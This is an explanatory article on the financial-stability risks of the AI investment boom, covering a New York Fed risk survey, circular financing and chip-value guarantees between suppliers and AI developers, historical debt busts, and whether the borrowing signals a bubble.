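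John Williams, president of the New York Fed, said in August that he did not see a bubble and that companies with high earnings were managing the extra borrowing, according to The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026). High earnings protect people who lend directly to Microsoft or Alphabet more than they protect people who lend to a separate company whose tenant can leave.

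### What 87 percent means in the Fed's survey

In September and October, New York Fed staff asked 23 people at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms about the main risks to financial stability over the next 12 to 18 months. AI was the most cited risk, named by 20 of the 23 (87 percent), up from 10 of 20 (50 percent) in the spring.

The survey does not measure how likely a crash is. Respondents who put the chance of AI causing a crisis at 5 percent and at 60 percent can both name AI as a risk. "AI" also covers several different fears, including high share prices, complicated loans and cyberattacks that use AI. The Fed does not present the answers as its own view, and its *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* says this about the spring edition.

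Respondents were also more worried in general. International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026) gives both sets of answers for five risks:

| Risk | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 50% | 87% |
| Fall in the prices of risky assets | 35% | 52% |
| Higher long-term interest rates | 20% | 48% |
| Cyberattacks | 20% | 43% |
| Government debt | 30% | 43% |

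AI made up 32 percent of all mentions of these five risks in both the spring and the autumn. War and an oil shock topped the full list in the spring. AI's rise probably reflects both attention moving away from oil and greater pessimism about almost everything.

### When suppliers pay their own customers

In circular financing, suppliers invest in or lend to their customers. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chips cost $4 billion to make.

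| Step | Chipmaker's cash | Chipmaker's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Buys shares in the developer | −$10 billion | Shares worth $10 billion |
| Sells chips to the developer | +$10 billion | Sales of $10 billion |
| Pays to make the chips | −$4 billion | Costs of $4 billion |
| Result | −$4 billion | $6 billion of profit, plus the shares |

The chipmaker reports a $6 billion profit, although its cash has fallen by $4 billion and no user of AI has paid anything. If the developer succeeds, the chipmaker has bought a valuable stake cheaply. If the developer fails, the chipmaker writes off the $10 billion of shares, and the $6 billion profit becomes a $4 billion loss. The sale is real in either case but is poor evidence of demand for AI.

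Suppliers can also help customers borrow from others. According to the Fed, chipmakers often guarantee the future value of chips that customers use as security for loans. Suppose a chipmaker promises that $10 billion of chips will still be worth $3 billion in four years. If they sell for only $1 billion, it must pay the $2 billion difference. Old chips are most likely to sell for so little when there is a surplus of computing, and the chipmaker's new chips would then be selling badly too.

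The Clark Center's finance panel disagreed about how dangerous this is, and Chicago Booth Review published three of the answers. Darrell Duffie of Stanford thinks the feedback between providers and users of money makes the system more fragile, though it is not necessarily inefficient. If the developer in the example cut its orders, the chipmaker would lose sales and its shares in the developer would lose value. The chipmaker might then invest less in its other customers, who would buy fewer chips.

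Campbell Harvey of Duke was uncertain. Nvidia's financing of its customers reminds people of Lucent and Nortel, two telecoms equipment makers that lent heavily to their customers in the 1990s, but he says that this financing is small relative to Nvidia's cash flow and that Nvidia's finances are much stronger than Lucent's were. This is a good reason to expect Nvidia to survive the failure of a few customers. It is less reassuring about a general slump, because most of Nvidia's cash flow comes from sales to the same industry.

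Jonathan Parker of MIT disagrees that supplier lending adds to the danger. He argues that when chipmakers lend to chip users, more of the risk stays inside the sector and away from banks and pension funds. That is correct for the $10 billion of shares in the example, where the chipmaker bears the whole loss. Guarantees have the opposite effect, since they encourage outsiders to make loans they would otherwise refuse. Judging by the Fed's figures for banks and life insurers, supplier money seems to have added to outside lending rather than replaced it. Pension funds are also exposed through the shares they own. AI firms' share of the American stock market rose from 24 to 40 percent between 2022 and 2025, according to the July BIS bulletin by Aldasoro and colleagues.

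### Railway bonds in 1873 and telecoms debt in 2001

Lenders lost heavily on American railway bonds after the panic of 1873 and on loans to fibre-optic companies after 2000. Most of the borrowers had no other large business, so they could not repay their debts if their railways or new cable networks carried too little traffic.

The hyperscalers have other businesses. 樊 reports the Fed's observation that, because of their cash flow, they avoided much of the borrowing that telecoms companies needed, at least until this year. Neoclouds, data-centre developers and separate companies like the one that owns Hyperion are more like the failed railways, and they depend on rent from a few tenants. Hyperscalers' guarantees would cover some of the losses, so trouble at these weaker firms could still spread to the hyperscalers.

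Lenders in 1873 had the advantage that the track behind their bonds would last for decades. Lenders to AI companies need to match the length of the loan to the life of the asset. If a company borrows $60 billion to buy chips that last six years and repays a fifteenth of it each year, it will still owe $36 billion when the chips are worthless, whereas a loan repaid over six years would leave no debt. The available evidence on this is fairly reassuring, because private credit loans to AI companies last just under five years on average, and the long-term Hyperion bonds pay for buildings and power, not chips.

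### What happens when an investment boom ends

In January, Aldasoro and colleagues compared six earlier investment booms in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, from oil drilling to commercial property. In the year after a boom ended, GDP growth was on average more than 1 percentage point lower than during the boom. The largest drop followed the dot-com boom, although that boom was small relative to GDP. They also found little evidence that growth over the following five years was higher than during the boom, even when new technology had driven the investment.

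Six cases are too few to establish a cause, and some slowdown is almost automatic because the rising investment had itself added to growth. But a slowdown as large as the BIS average would need causes beyond the direct loss of AI investment. If foreign suppliers bore 58 percent of the loss, stopping all American AI investment would directly remove only about 0.75 percent of American GDP. Halving it, which is more likely, would remove less than 0.4 percent.

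Falling share prices are the most obvious way an AI bust could damage the wider economy. If a crash cost American households $10 trillion and they cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for every dollar lost, consumption would fall by $300 billion, or nearly 1 percent of GDP. That is more than the direct effect of ending AI investment altogether, and little of it would depend on whether the companies building data centres had borrowed. Debt could add to the damage if lenders with losses on data centres stopped lending to ordinary businesses. The January bulletin described the risks to the economy and the financial system as "moderate", but it appeared before most of this year's borrowing.

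### Whether borrowing is a sign of a bubble

Companies normally borrow to build things that last. A power station earns money over thirty years, so its owner has good reason to pay for it over a similar period. The hyperscalers also started with unusually little debt, and some of their recent borrowing only brings them closer to the debt levels of other large companies.

Borrowing adds little to what the spending figures already show. Once the builders' spending exceeds their cash flow, they need outside money whether or not the data centres prove worthwhile. The rise to $680 billion would have happened in either case, so it is weak evidence about whether the investment is sound.

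The terms of the loans are more informative. Careless lenders would accept long loans against short-lived chips, or guarantees from companies that would be in trouble at the same time as the borrower. Such guarantees are already common, since chipmakers are guaranteeing the value of their own chips. 樊 reports that financially strong companies still pay a smaller interest premium over government bonds than their long-run median, even though AI companies are selling so many new bonds. Lenders may be right that such companies can repay them from older businesses. The premium has begun to rise slightly for weaker borrowers, whose lenders depend most on AI being profitable.
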